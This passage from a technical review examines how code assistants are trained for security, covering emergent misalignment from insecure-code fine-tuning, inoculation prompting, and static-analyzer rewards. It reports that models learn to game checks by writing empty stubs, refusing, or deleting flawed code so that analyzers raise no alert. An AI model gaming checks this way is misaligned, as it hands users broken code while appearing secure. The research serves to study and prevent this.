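This is attractive for a developer who relies on raters, because the developer doesn't know which approved programs have flaws and would have to add the instruction to all of them. But none of the four settings that Wichers and colleagues tested involved vulnerabilities. They also found that an instruction usually worked better if it brought out the behavior more strongly before training. If an assistant already leaves out the ownership check on the invoice page 95% of the time, an instruction to leave it out can raise that rate only slightly, so it may not offer much protection.

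Inoculated models can also misbehave again when part of a prompt resembles the training context. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the "evil assistant" training on GPT-4.1 and found misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The worst instruction they tested produced misaligned answers about 31% of the time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when the model's internal representations of them are closer to those of the original inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation instruction with a small, removable set of weights trained to produce the bad behavior, and reports that unexpected triggers then have a much weaker effect.

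Inoculation may work better when a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then used the inoculation instruction as a trigger. When prompted with it, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. They also cite Anthropic's report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

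### Does this happen in ordinary training?

Every answer in the original dataset had a flaw that the user had not asked for. Flaws that raters approve by mistake are rarer, they are mixed with a lot of good code, and nobody planted them to harm the user. No published study seems to have measured emergent misalignment under all these conditions together, but several have changed one condition at a time.

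Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Even mild misalignment was absent at 25% insecure code, but it was present at 75%. The internal feature associated with bad characters was already more active at 5%, so a model that shows no misalignment in tests may still have changed.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. In the second condition below, they told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

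| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Plain question | Question with Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared with the template even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, which is a plausible share in ordinary training. However, the mixture differed from real training data. Its benign examples were general conversations and its coding examples were all insecure, so anything that looked like code was a reliable sign of bad behavior. Most code in real training data is not associated with bad behavior in this way.

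Misalignment could still appear only on prompts that resemble the bad training examples. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions, but between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were reworded to mention fishing, seafood or the sea. The flaws that raters miss may cluster similarly. If raters catch SQL injection but approve code with missing ownership checks, the bad examples will be concentrated in programs that show private records. Nobody has tested whether a model would learn to associate such programs with broader misbehavior.

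The best evidence on accidental flaws comes from another experiment by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that human programmers had written for real projects. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misaligned answers stayed below 1%, and the feature for bad characters was not very active. Every example was supposed to be vulnerable, so the share of flawed code was higher than it would be in ordinary training.

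The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Incoherence appeared after 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that passed the filter had probably received little training. The functions also came without their surrounding code, which may have made the flaws hard to recognize. Wang and colleagues say they can't rule out emergent misalignment from human-written data.

These mixture experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, and preference training could weaken or strengthen the effect. The compared answers often come from the assistant itself, so approving a flaw it already writes regularly may change little. But a rater who picks the vulnerable program also marks the secure one as the answer to avoid. If the two programs differ in little else, DPO trains the assistant directly on the flaw.

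Reinforcement learning can also produce misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, including insecure code, they found significant misalignment in many of the areas they tested. Their grader was designed to reward bad answers consistently, whereas a rater who misses flaws rewards them only some of the time.

These results make it unlikely that occasional mistaken approvals would turn an assistant openly hostile, but a weak effect that appears only with the kind of code raters misjudge is harder to rule out.

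### The missing experiment

In a direct test, an assistant that has finished supervised fine-tuning would write pairs of answers to ordinary coding requests. Raters would compare the answers without special instructions about security. Expert review and exploit tests would then show which programs have vulnerabilities.

The researchers would train four copies of the assistant on the same requests and answers:

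- one with the raters' original choices
- one with the choices corrected wherever a rater had preferred a vulnerable program to a secure one
- one with the same number of wrong choices, spread at random over all types of flaw
- one with the raters' choices, but with requests that give an innocent reason for each approved flaw

The copy with corrected choices is the essential comparison, because any fine-tuning can shift a model's behavior a little. The copy with random mistakes would show whether it matters that the mistakes are clustered, and the copy with innocent reasons would repeat the teaching control under realistic conditions.

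The coding pairs should also be mixed with other training data in realistic proportions. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They added examples of bad behavior to two real post-training datasets, at 10%, 25% and 50%, and compared the results with clean versions. For missed vulnerabilities, the range should extend down to 1% or less. Which bad examples are included also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing a fifth of the harmful examples from a dataset could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. The experiment would therefore need several different samples of rater mistakes.

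After training, the researchers would ask each copy about unrelated subjects in three ways: plainly, inside a coding template, and inside a request that resembles the flawed programs, such as one about customer records. If the copy trained on corrected choices gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time and the copy trained on the raters' choices 0.5%, the researchers would need about 3,000 independent answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The common test of eight questions with 100 answers each provides only 800.

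## Can static analysis supply the missing penalty?

A static analyzer can check thousands of programs for flaws that unit tests don't cover, without anyone reading the code. This makes it the least labor-intensive candidate for supplying the penalty that raters don't. Several research groups have trained models on analyzers' findings and reported large gains, but the gains often shrink when someone also checks that the code works or grades it by a different method.

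### How an analyzer finds the SQL injection

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used tools. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs checks on it. Semgrep compares the code with a library of written patterns. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, stores the program in a database and can follow data from one function into another.

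Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a detector that also follows data. Applied to the user lookup with the pasted query, this kind of analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. The detector rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from.
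2. It marks `name` as a source, because the text may come from a user.
3. It marks `query` too, because `query` contains `name`.
4. It finds that `query` reaches `db.execute`, a sink, as the text of a command. Nothing on the way made the input safe, so it raises an alert.

In the parameterized version, `query` is a fixed string, so the detector raises no alert.

The last step depends on what the detector accepts as making input safe. If it accepted any attempt at cleaning, deleting apostrophes would suppress the alert, even where an attacker could bypass that fix. Yao and colleagues chose a strict detector that catches more flaws but produces more false positives. They argue that this steers the model toward code that is easy to reason about. Their programs are also short and self-contained, so the detector doesn't have to follow data through a large project.

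### Why it passes the invoice page

The same procedure finds nothing wrong with the invoice page, where the query is already parameterized. Adding `AND owner_id = ?` changes which rows the query returns but not how the data moves, so the analyzer reports no problem in either version.

The analyzer can't score the version with the ownership check higher unless it has the rule that customers may read only their own invoices, and that rule isn't in the code. Lunghi and colleagues write that pattern-based rules can't detect missing authorization checks or business logic flaws.

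A company could configure its analyzer to flag any query on the `invoices` table that has no condition on `owner_id`, and this would catch the flaw. The same rule would wrongly flag the page that lets accountants open every invoice, unless somebody added an exception. A person who knows the business has to supply the missing information for both the rule and the exception, and again for each new table and company.

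The detector of Yao and colleagues covers 18 types of weakness, including missing authorization. Benchmark designers can build a detector to look for authorization checks because they know which tasks need them, but an assistant that writes code for strangers' projects has no list of those tasks.

### Training on repaired code

The most direct use of an analyzer is to produce training examples. In *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) started with 2,042 programs in which CodeQL had found a flaw. They gave each one to GPT-4 with CodeQL's report and a hint about how to fix that type of flaw, then ran CodeQL on the result. CodeQL found no flaws in 1,776 of the repaired programs, which became the training set.

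In a smaller test with 30 programs for each of five flaws, GPT-4 repaired about 43% of the programs when asked only to find and fix any vulnerability, 63% when given CodeQL's report, and 84% when given both the report and the hint. The test used CodeQL to determine which programs had been repaired.

The training is supervised fine-tuning with one change. The loss for a repaired program is

L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

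where xₜ is token number t, and mₜ is 1 if the repair inserted or changed that token and 0 otherwise. For the user lookup, the model would train on the question mark and on `, (name,)`, and on almost nothing else. This avoids spreading the signal over the whole program. But as in other supervised fine-tuning, the model gets no direct penalty for the pasted query.

The method also has the model complete the list of imported libraries before it writes the program, because many repairs depend on a library that the original code never imported. For CodeGen-350M, a very small model, training alone cut the number of vulnerable Python programs on one benchmark from 281 to 174. Adding the two-step procedure cut it to 81, so the procedure accounted for nearly half of the total reduction.

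The full method cut the number of vulnerable programs from 522 to 117 on the largest model tested, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters. The model solved 72.0% of ordinary programming problems at least once in ten attempts, up from 70.5%.

ProSec, another method from 2024, uses preference training. It generates coding requests likely to bring out a particular weakness, collects the model's vulnerable answers and repaired versions of them, and trains the model to prefer the repairs. It also adds pairs based on the model's normal code to protect the model's other abilities.

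For the user lookup, the parameterized query would be the preferred answer and the pasted query the rejected one. Besides cost, this method has an advantage over human raters because a rater who misses a flaw may still pick the vulnerable version, while a flaw the analyzer misses produces no pair. The model therefore learns nothing about the ownership check, but it isn't directly taught to leave the check out.

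### The analyzer's verdict as a reward

REAL, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines the detector with unit tests:

r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function

Here r_quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the fraction of unit tests passed. A program that fails to run gets −1. The paper's overview describes a plain average of the two parts, so α = 0.5. With that value and tests like those described at the beginning, the example programs would score as follows.

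| Program | r_quality | r_function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lookup, parameterized | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User lookup, pasted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| User lookup that runs but does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invoice page with ownership check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invoice page without it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards for the two working user lookups now differ by 0.5, whereas unit tests alone gave them the same reward. Under the ideal-training formula used earlier for preference training, with β = 0.1, this margin multiplies the odds of secure code by about 148. An assistant that wrote the parameterized query 70% of the time before training would write it 99.7% of the time afterward. The margin for the invoice page is still zero, assuming the detector has no rule about invoices.

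The third row shows why the tests are necessary. An empty function scores as high as a working one with an SQL injection vulnerability. In an early experiment that rewarded only clean results from the detector, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to write empty programs or just comments.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on two sets of security tasks. SafeSQL contains only database queries, and SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of weakness. The results for the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters, show what each part of the reward contributed.

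| Reward used in training | SafeSQL: works | No flaw detected | Both | SecCodePLT+: works | No flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Unit tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

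In the second row, the share of the model's SafeSQL programs that worked and had no detected flaw fell from 59% before training to 3.5% after training on unit tests alone. The other two model sizes also ended up with detected flaws in more than nine out of ten programs. The detector's strictness can't explain the drop, because the same detector had passed 88% of the programs before training.

A plausible guess is that queries with pasted-in values passed the tests more often than parameterized ones, perhaps because a small model easily puts the values for several placeholders in the wrong order. Whatever the cause, the result is direct evidence that test-based reinforcement learning can train secure habits out of a model, and that adding a security term to the reward can prevent this.

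Ordinary fine-tuning on secure solutions was competitive with REAL. It brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 72.9% on SafeSQL and 46.3% on SecCodePLT+. For the smallest model, it beat REAL on SecCodePLT+ (45.7% against 39.6%). REAL's advantage is that it needs no reference solutions, but it does need unit tests for every task.

### Teaching the rules first

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) added a teaching stage before training the model with rewards. They gave the model written security rules and, for each request, a hint about the flaw that request was likely to produce. The model wrote a short security analysis followed by its answer. The researchers kept the answers that passed their checks and fine-tuned the model on them without showing it the detailed rules. For a request to load a YAML file (a common format for settings), the model learned to write a reminder to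 use `yaml.safe_load` instead of the unsafe `yaml.load`. An early attempt to skip this stage failed because the original model seldom wrote reasoning good enough to reward.

Reinforcement learning followed, using GRPO. The analyzer was Amazon's CodeGuru, and a security request earned

- 1 for an answer that contained code with no finding of medium or higher severity
- 0.8 for a refusal that contained no code
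- 0 for vulnerable code

The researchers chose 0.8 as a compromise. With a reward of 0 or 1, the model learned to write no code, because a response without code always counted as secure. But the model also had to refuse requests for malicious code, so the researchers didn't want to penalize every refusal.

This gives the model an incentive to refuse unless its code is likely to pass the analyzer. If the code passes with probability p, writing it earns an average reward of p, so refusing earns more reward whenever p is below 0.8. Other training tasks seem to have counteracted this incentive, since refusing harmless coding problems or security questions earned nothing. On a set of harmless requests containing security vocabulary, a 14-billion-parameter version answered 97.3% with code that passed CodeGuru, up from 83.9%.

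The full 32-billion-parameter model produced code without detected flaws in 80.8% of cases on CyberSecEval and 94.8% on CodeLMSec. The best of the five other models tested, which included OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 72.3% and 78.1%. Those competitors are now old, and comparing different companies' models gives only weak evidence about the training method. The experiments on the smaller version, discussed below, give better evidence.

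### When the security term is constant

A model learns nothing from a security reward if every program gets the same score. *SecureCodeRL*, a small pilot study from January 2026, shows how this can happen. Bandit supplied the security term, which made up 40% of the reward. To help a weak model get started, the functional term gave partial credit: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and more for passing tests.

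The final model, trained from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, wrote valid Python for 12 of 20 problems and passed at least one test on only one of them. Yet Bandit flagged no problems in any of the 20 programs, or in any program from the other three versions tested. The security term therefore added 0.4 to every score, which equals the average reward of 0.40 reported for three of the four versions.

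This happened partly because the tasks were programming puzzles, which can be solved without a database or user accounts and rarely involve anything an attacker would want. Some of the clean results are also uninformative. One version wrote valid Python for only 3 of the 20 problems, and an analyzer can't report vulnerabilities in a program it can't parse.

The study presents the numbers as a check that the software worked, which is fair for 20 problems. But a developer who adds an analyzer to a larger set of existing coding tasks, and finds that nearly all the code is clean, may have learned only that the tasks don't test security.

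### Flaws that analyzers miss

A vulnerable program loses reward only if the analyzer finds the flaw. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran three analyzers on the same AI-written programs. In one set of 1,140 tasks, CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. A developer using CodeQL as the reward would have concluded that almost none of the programs needed fixing.

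The researchers then read a random sample of programs from another benchmark. They say the sample had 44 programs, but their results add up to 42. Half of those 42 had a flaw.

| Analyzer | Flawed programs flagged (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |

The three tools combined would still have missed at least a third of the 21 flaws. They would have found 14 if no two had found the same flaw, and only 9 if their findings had overlapped completely.

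Reading the code doesn't always settle whether it is vulnerable either. Dai and colleagues illustrate CodeQL's misses with a function that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands. The request asked for a function that runs "the provided backup shell script". Whether that is a vulnerability depends on who provides the script, which is not clear from the code or the request.

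Static analyzers also missed many flaws in other tests, though the miss rate varied widely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of the programs and people found it in 74%. The same review reports that CyberSecEval's own detector had 79% recall against human labels. Recall depends heavily on which flaws the sample contains and which rules the tool has.

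The misses affect the training data as well as the reward. For PurpCode, Liu, Diwan and colleagues collected 8,005 pieces of Python code from a public database of known vulnerabilities. CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in 1,934 (24%), though some flaws may have become unrecognizable once the code was separated from its project. The researchers built their training requests only from the confirmed examples, so the model never practiced on the kinds of flaws CodeGuru tends to miss. One of the most common types in the final collection was failing to close a file after an error, which is seldom a serious security problem.

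Static analyzers are also limited in the languages and weaknesses they cover. Bandit handles only Python, and CodeGuru's 131 documented Python checks cover a fraction of the more than 900 entries in the CWE catalogue. However, training can generalize to other languages. PurpCode's security training was mostly about Python, but the paper reports better scores in every other language tested, including Java and Rust.

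Speed has turned out to be manageable. Analyzers are slow to start, so running CodeGuru separately on each answer slowed PurpCode's training. The researchers instead packed many answers together as if they were one project, which let them check thousands in under a minute. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* cites both speed and accuracy in its case for a learned judge.

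### Flags on secure code

False positives matter as much as misses, because the reward teaches security only through the difference between the two kinds of program. Suppose a program earns 1 if the analyzer finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Vulnerable programs then earn 1 − recall on average. Secure programs earn 1 − f, where f is the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags. The average advantage of secure code is therefore

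recall − f

An analyzer that flags 90% of vulnerable programs sounds good, but if it also flags 90% of secure ones, its reward favors neither.

Lunghi and colleagues measured how well the combined alerts of Semgrep and Bandit matched real insecurity in working programs. They used three Python benchmarks that assess security in other ways: SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench attacks the running program, and RiskyPy uses an AI judge. The table gives the results over three runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest model in the study. The counts were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

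| Benchmark | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) | +1.9 |
| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) | −3.4 |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) | +7.7 |

None of these differences is large enough to make a good reward. The analyzers flagged almost nothing on SecEvalPlus and almost everything on RiskyPy. RiskyPy was the most favorable case possible because it includes only tasks on which an analyzer flagged a model's solution.

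These averages are a rough guide to training because they combine hundreds of rules, some of which may be excellent. GRPO also depends on whether the analyzer can distinguish between answers to the same request, which it often can for SQL injection. On BaxBench, one bad rule accounts for much of the trouble, as described below.

### Grading with the tool that gave the reward

A model trained to avoid an analyzer's alerts will naturally trigger fewer of them. That shows the training worked in a narrow sense, but it can't reveal flaws that the analyzer misses. Much of the evidence above has this weakness. HexaCoder used CodeQL to select vulnerable programs, check the repairs and evaluate the trained models. REAL used the same detector for both the reward and the security score.

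One comparison in REAL shows the problem with grading a model using the same detector it was trained on. Yao and colleagues trained one copy of the model with the detector and another with security tests instead, then graded both with the detector. On SecCodePLT+, 61.6% of the detector-trained copy's programs both worked and passed the detector, compared with 31.7% of the other copy's. The detector-trained copy also wrote working code more often, 75.6% of the time against 63.4%. That measurement didn't involve the detector, so the copy's advantage didn't come entirely from being graded by the detector it was trained on.

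Researchers can reply that code that avoids an alert usually avoids the flaw too, at least for flaws like SQL injection that have a standard fix. They can also grade with a different tool. *PurpCode*'s controlled experiments allow a comparison because its benchmarks use different graders. Each column starts from the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. SafeCoder is an older method that trains partly on fixes written by human programmers.

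| Benchmark | Grader | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python) | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Liu, Diwan and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's original pattern-matching detector because they considered it inaccurate. But they replaced it with CodeGuru, which had also supplied the reward, so the first row is circular for PurpCode. The second row uses CodeQL, so it isn't circular, at least not directly. The gain there is very large, which means that what the model learned from CodeGuru also improved its results under CodeQL.

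CWEval is the only one of the three benchmarks that also requires the program to work, and the full method gained four points on it. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 tasks. If there are 25, the full method solved one more task, ProSec solved two more and SafeCoder solved seven fewer. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show whether PurpCode or ProSec is better. It does show that a CodeLMSec score can rise from 40% to 98% while the share of programs that are both secure and working on CWEval hardly changes.

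A second analyzer is also a weaker check than it seems. Lunghi and colleagues point out that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, such as `eval` and unsafe XML parsing, so the two tools' alerts tend to rise and fall together. When tools do differ, their results can conflict on whether a method helps. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, which rewrites the request until Bandit finds nothing in the resulting code. For two of their models on one benchmark, security improved according to Bandit but declined according to Bearer.

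### Deleting the risky part

The simplest way to avoid an alert is to leave out the code that causes it. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for securing code on 146 programs by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite that worked but had a detected flaw. One method, PromSec, turned 63 of them into programs that raised no alert but no longer worked. In 58 of those, it had removed the code with the flaw. Across all four methods, removal explained 143 of the 183 such cases. One of the resulting programs contained only import lines and the first line of an empty function.

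When an evaluation measures security and function on separate tasks, a model can score well on both by writing empty functions for requests that involve files or databases and working code for ordinary programming problems. HexaCoder's evaluation used separate tasks and so had this gap.

Testing the same programs for both security and functionality gives much lower figures. With GPT-3.5, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed every unit test and all three analyzers fell from 32% to 24%. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports even larger gaps. According to CodeQL alone, 98.5% of PromSec's programs were secure, but only 15.5% also worked and passed the other analyzers. Adding these requirements lowered the figure for SafeCoder from 54.6% to 10.2%, and for SVEN, an earlier method of the same type, from 66.3% to 7.0%.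 Between 37% and 60% of the outputs didn't work, and analyzers disproportionately classified those as secure.

Deletion can't explain REAL's results, because its programs worked more often after training than before. Including unit tests in the reward seems to be an effective defense against deletion, as long as the tests cover what the program is supposed to do. PurpCode's defense is weaker. It requires a secure answer to contain code, but its security requests come without tests, so a harmless stub could earn the full reward. The model's general programming ability hardly changed, which suggests that it didn't start writing stubs everywhere, but it may still have written them for the risky requests. The small gain on CWEval doesn't settle whether it did.

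### Following the alert instead of the task

Even a program that still works may pass the analyzer's checks without being more secure. Lunghi and colleagues looked for this by running Semgrep after every line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, they deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommendation to the request, and let the model continue. They also told the model in the request to follow the recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

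BaxBench tasks require the server to accept connections from other machines, so it must listen on the address `0.0.0.0`. This conflicts with a Semgrep rule that flags the address because it can expose a program that should stay private. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting despite the instruction to put the task first.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs with a Semgrep alert fell from 34.1% to 3.6%. Successful attacks also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this is weak evidence of better security because neither attackers nor users could reach many of the programs anymore. The share of programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both secure and functional fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

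On RiskyPy, the researchers compared four ways of giving a model the analyzer's alerts, each on three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that the AI judge considered secure rose significantly in only 2. When Qwen2.5-72B repaired its programs until Semgrep found nothing, the share that worked and raised no alert rose from 19.2% to 48.9%, while the share that worked and that the judge considered secure fell from 34.7% to 30.1%.

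The judge is an imperfect standard. Two experienced engineers agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with them on 28 of those 33. With 73 tasks, this noise could hide some real improvements, but it can't easily explain why the number of clean programs more than doubled with no sign of better security.

These experiments show how a model reacts to an alert, but they involved no training, and a reward might have a different effect. There is reason to expect a worse one, because a model trained on the analyzer's verdict gets the full security reward for any change that removes the alert, whether or not it removes the flaw. For example, the model could earn the reward by moving the pasted query into a helper function that the analyzer can't follow.

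The damage varies by rule. Lunghi and colleagues found that alerts helped most when the fix was local. For example, replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one did more good than harm on two of the three models. Switching to a parameterized query is also a local fix. Before training, a developer could test each rule on programs whose security someone has checked by other means, and keep only the rules that flag vulnerable code much more often than secure code. The rule against `0.0.0.0` would probably fail that test on web servers, while a good rule for SQL injection should pass it.

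## Do labels from security experts solve the problem?

To learn which analyzer rules are reliable, a developer needs someone to check programs independently, and a security expert is the natural choice. Experts could also replace ordinary raters.

Security experts' knowledge can reach the model in several ways. An expert can compare two of the assistant's answers, as a rater does, and choose the parameterized user lookup, but each comparison covers only one pair of programs. The maintainer of a real project can find a pasted query and commit a fix, which leaves both an insecure and a secure version in the project's public history. This costs the model's developer almost nothing, because the maintainer has already done the work. An expert can also write something reusable, such as a coding rule or a seed task (a sample request from which a developer generates many similar ones). A good rule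 can apply to millions of programs.

### Turning committed fixes into training data

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) examined three collections of GitHub commits that were supposed to fix vulnerabilities and found that many didn't. One collection, which had selected commits by keyword, listed a commit as the fix for a file-access flaw because its message contained "path" and "fix", but the commit had only renamed a directory. Other commits fixed a real flaw but also tidied up unrelated code.

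The researchers sorted through the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs, each a function before and after a fix. The pairs cover nine types of weakness, none of which concerns authorization. SQL injection is the largest group, with 204 pairs.

Their method, SVEN, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains two short sequences of numbers called prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, which steer the model somewhat like a hidden instruction. Training treats the text that the fix changed differently from the rest. In the changed text, each prefix learns to produce its own version, and a further loss pushes the two prefixes apart. For a token x in the secure version, that loss is

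−log [ P(x | secure prefix) / (P(x | secure prefix) + P(x | vulnerable prefix)) ]

In the user lookup, x could be the question mark. If its probability is 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the vulnerable prefix (invented numbers), the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. In the unchanged text, a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, to preserve its ability to write working code.

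CodeGen-2.7B, a small open model, wrote secure programs 59.1% of the time without the secure prefix and 92.3% of the time with it, as measured with CodeQL. He and Vechev also trained a version on about 19 times as many pairs, which they had not sorted by hand. That version did worse on security and functional correctness, even though the larger set included all the good pairs.

Sorting by hand is slow, so He, Vero and colleagues (2024) automated it for SafeCoder, their method in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. They started with 145 million commits. Keywords and a limit on the size of the change reduced these to about 150,000, and CodeQL could analyze the code for 25,000 of them. In 1,211 cases, CodeQL found a given type of flaw before the commit and none of that type afterward. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465 examples, to which they added the SVEN pairs.

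SafeCoder trains the model itself on a mixture of these examples and ordinary instructions. It also penalizes the insecure version by adding −log(1 − P) to the loss for each changed token, where P is the model's probability for that token. A token from the pasted query adds 2.3 when P is 0.9 and 0.11 when P is 0.1. HexaCoder's fine-tuning had no such penalty.

The six models trained this way wrote secure code about 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary instruction tuning. The smallest, StarCoder-1B, did so 92.1% of the time. Its rate fell to 79.9% when the researchers applied the loss to whole programs instead of the changed parts, and to 87.0% when they dropped the penalty on insecure tokens.

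Maintainers wrote SafeCoder's fixes, but SafeCoder used CodeQL both to choose which fixes to train on and to evaluate the results. If a maintainer added the missing ownership check to the invoice page, the number of CodeQL alerts presumably wouldn't change, so SafeCoder would discard the fix.

### What later tests found

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) retested SVEN on 91 tasks with unit tests. SVEN beat the unmodified CodeGen by 18.26 percentage points on security alone, but by only 3.07 points (29.14% against 26.07%) when programs also had to work.

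Dai and colleagues found more serious damage when they applied both methods to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Of the programs that had been secure and working on one benchmark, 59% stopped working with SVEN and 28% with SafeCoder. Deleting the risky part was again a common cause, accounting for 52 of the 69 cases in which SVEN removed an alert but broke the program.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, only 5.8% of SVEN's programs and 3.0% of SafeCoder's passed unit tests that check both function and security. The 7.0% and 10.2% quoted earlier from the same paper are less believable, because they supposedly count only programs that passed these tests and every other check, and adding checks can't raise the pass rate. The paper gives no results for the same models without SVEN or SafeCoder, so the low scores don't show that the methods made anything worse.

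The same study also tested the effect of rewording comments in the requests. Changing comments such as "validate inputs" to "disable input validation" lowered CodeQL's security rate by 13 points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. A model that follows such a comment is arguably doing its job. Rewriting the comments as a beginner's questions is a fairer test, and it lowered the rate by 9 points for SVEN and 3 for SafeCoder.

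SVEN and SafeCoder mainly taught models to avoid the types of weakness covered by their training data. On four types left out of SVEN's training, the security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1%, but on 13 others it rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. On weaknesses outside SafeCoder's training set, one of the four models tested improved by about 10 points, two hardly changed and one got 4 points worse.

The broken programs may result from the lack of unit tests during training rather than from expert labels. Neither method ran such tests, and REAL's results suggest that running them prevents much of this damage. The models are also long obsolete. But the training transferred only narrowly to new flaws, which is a problem for any plan to cover more than 900 CWE entries with labeled examples.

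### How accurate are the labels?

Most data sets of vulnerable code are much larger than SVEN's and were checked much less. Their creators typically label a function as vulnerable whenever a fix changed it. Three groups of researchers checked random samples of these functions by hand. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) covers 70 from each data set. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers 50, and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) covers 100. The table shows the share of labels that the researchers judged correct.

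| Data set | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25% (from an earlier study) | 39% |
| DiverseVul | | 60% (from an earlier study) | 65% |
| D2A | 29% | | |
| SVEN | | 94% | |

SVEN's hand-sorted labels are clearly the best. The other sets often mislabel functions that changed only as a side effect of a fix. For example, if a maintainer repairs a function by adding an argument, every function that calls it has to change too, and the data set labels all the callers as vulnerable. Such changes caused 38% to 66% of the false labels that Risse and colleagues found.

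D2A gives reason to doubt SafeCoder's labels, which also come from analyzer alerts that disappeared after a commit. But more than 97% of D2A's alerts belonged to the analyzer's least reliable class, and SafeCoder considered only small commits with relevant keywords. So SafeCoder's labels are probably much better than D2A's, though they may still be worse than SVEN's.

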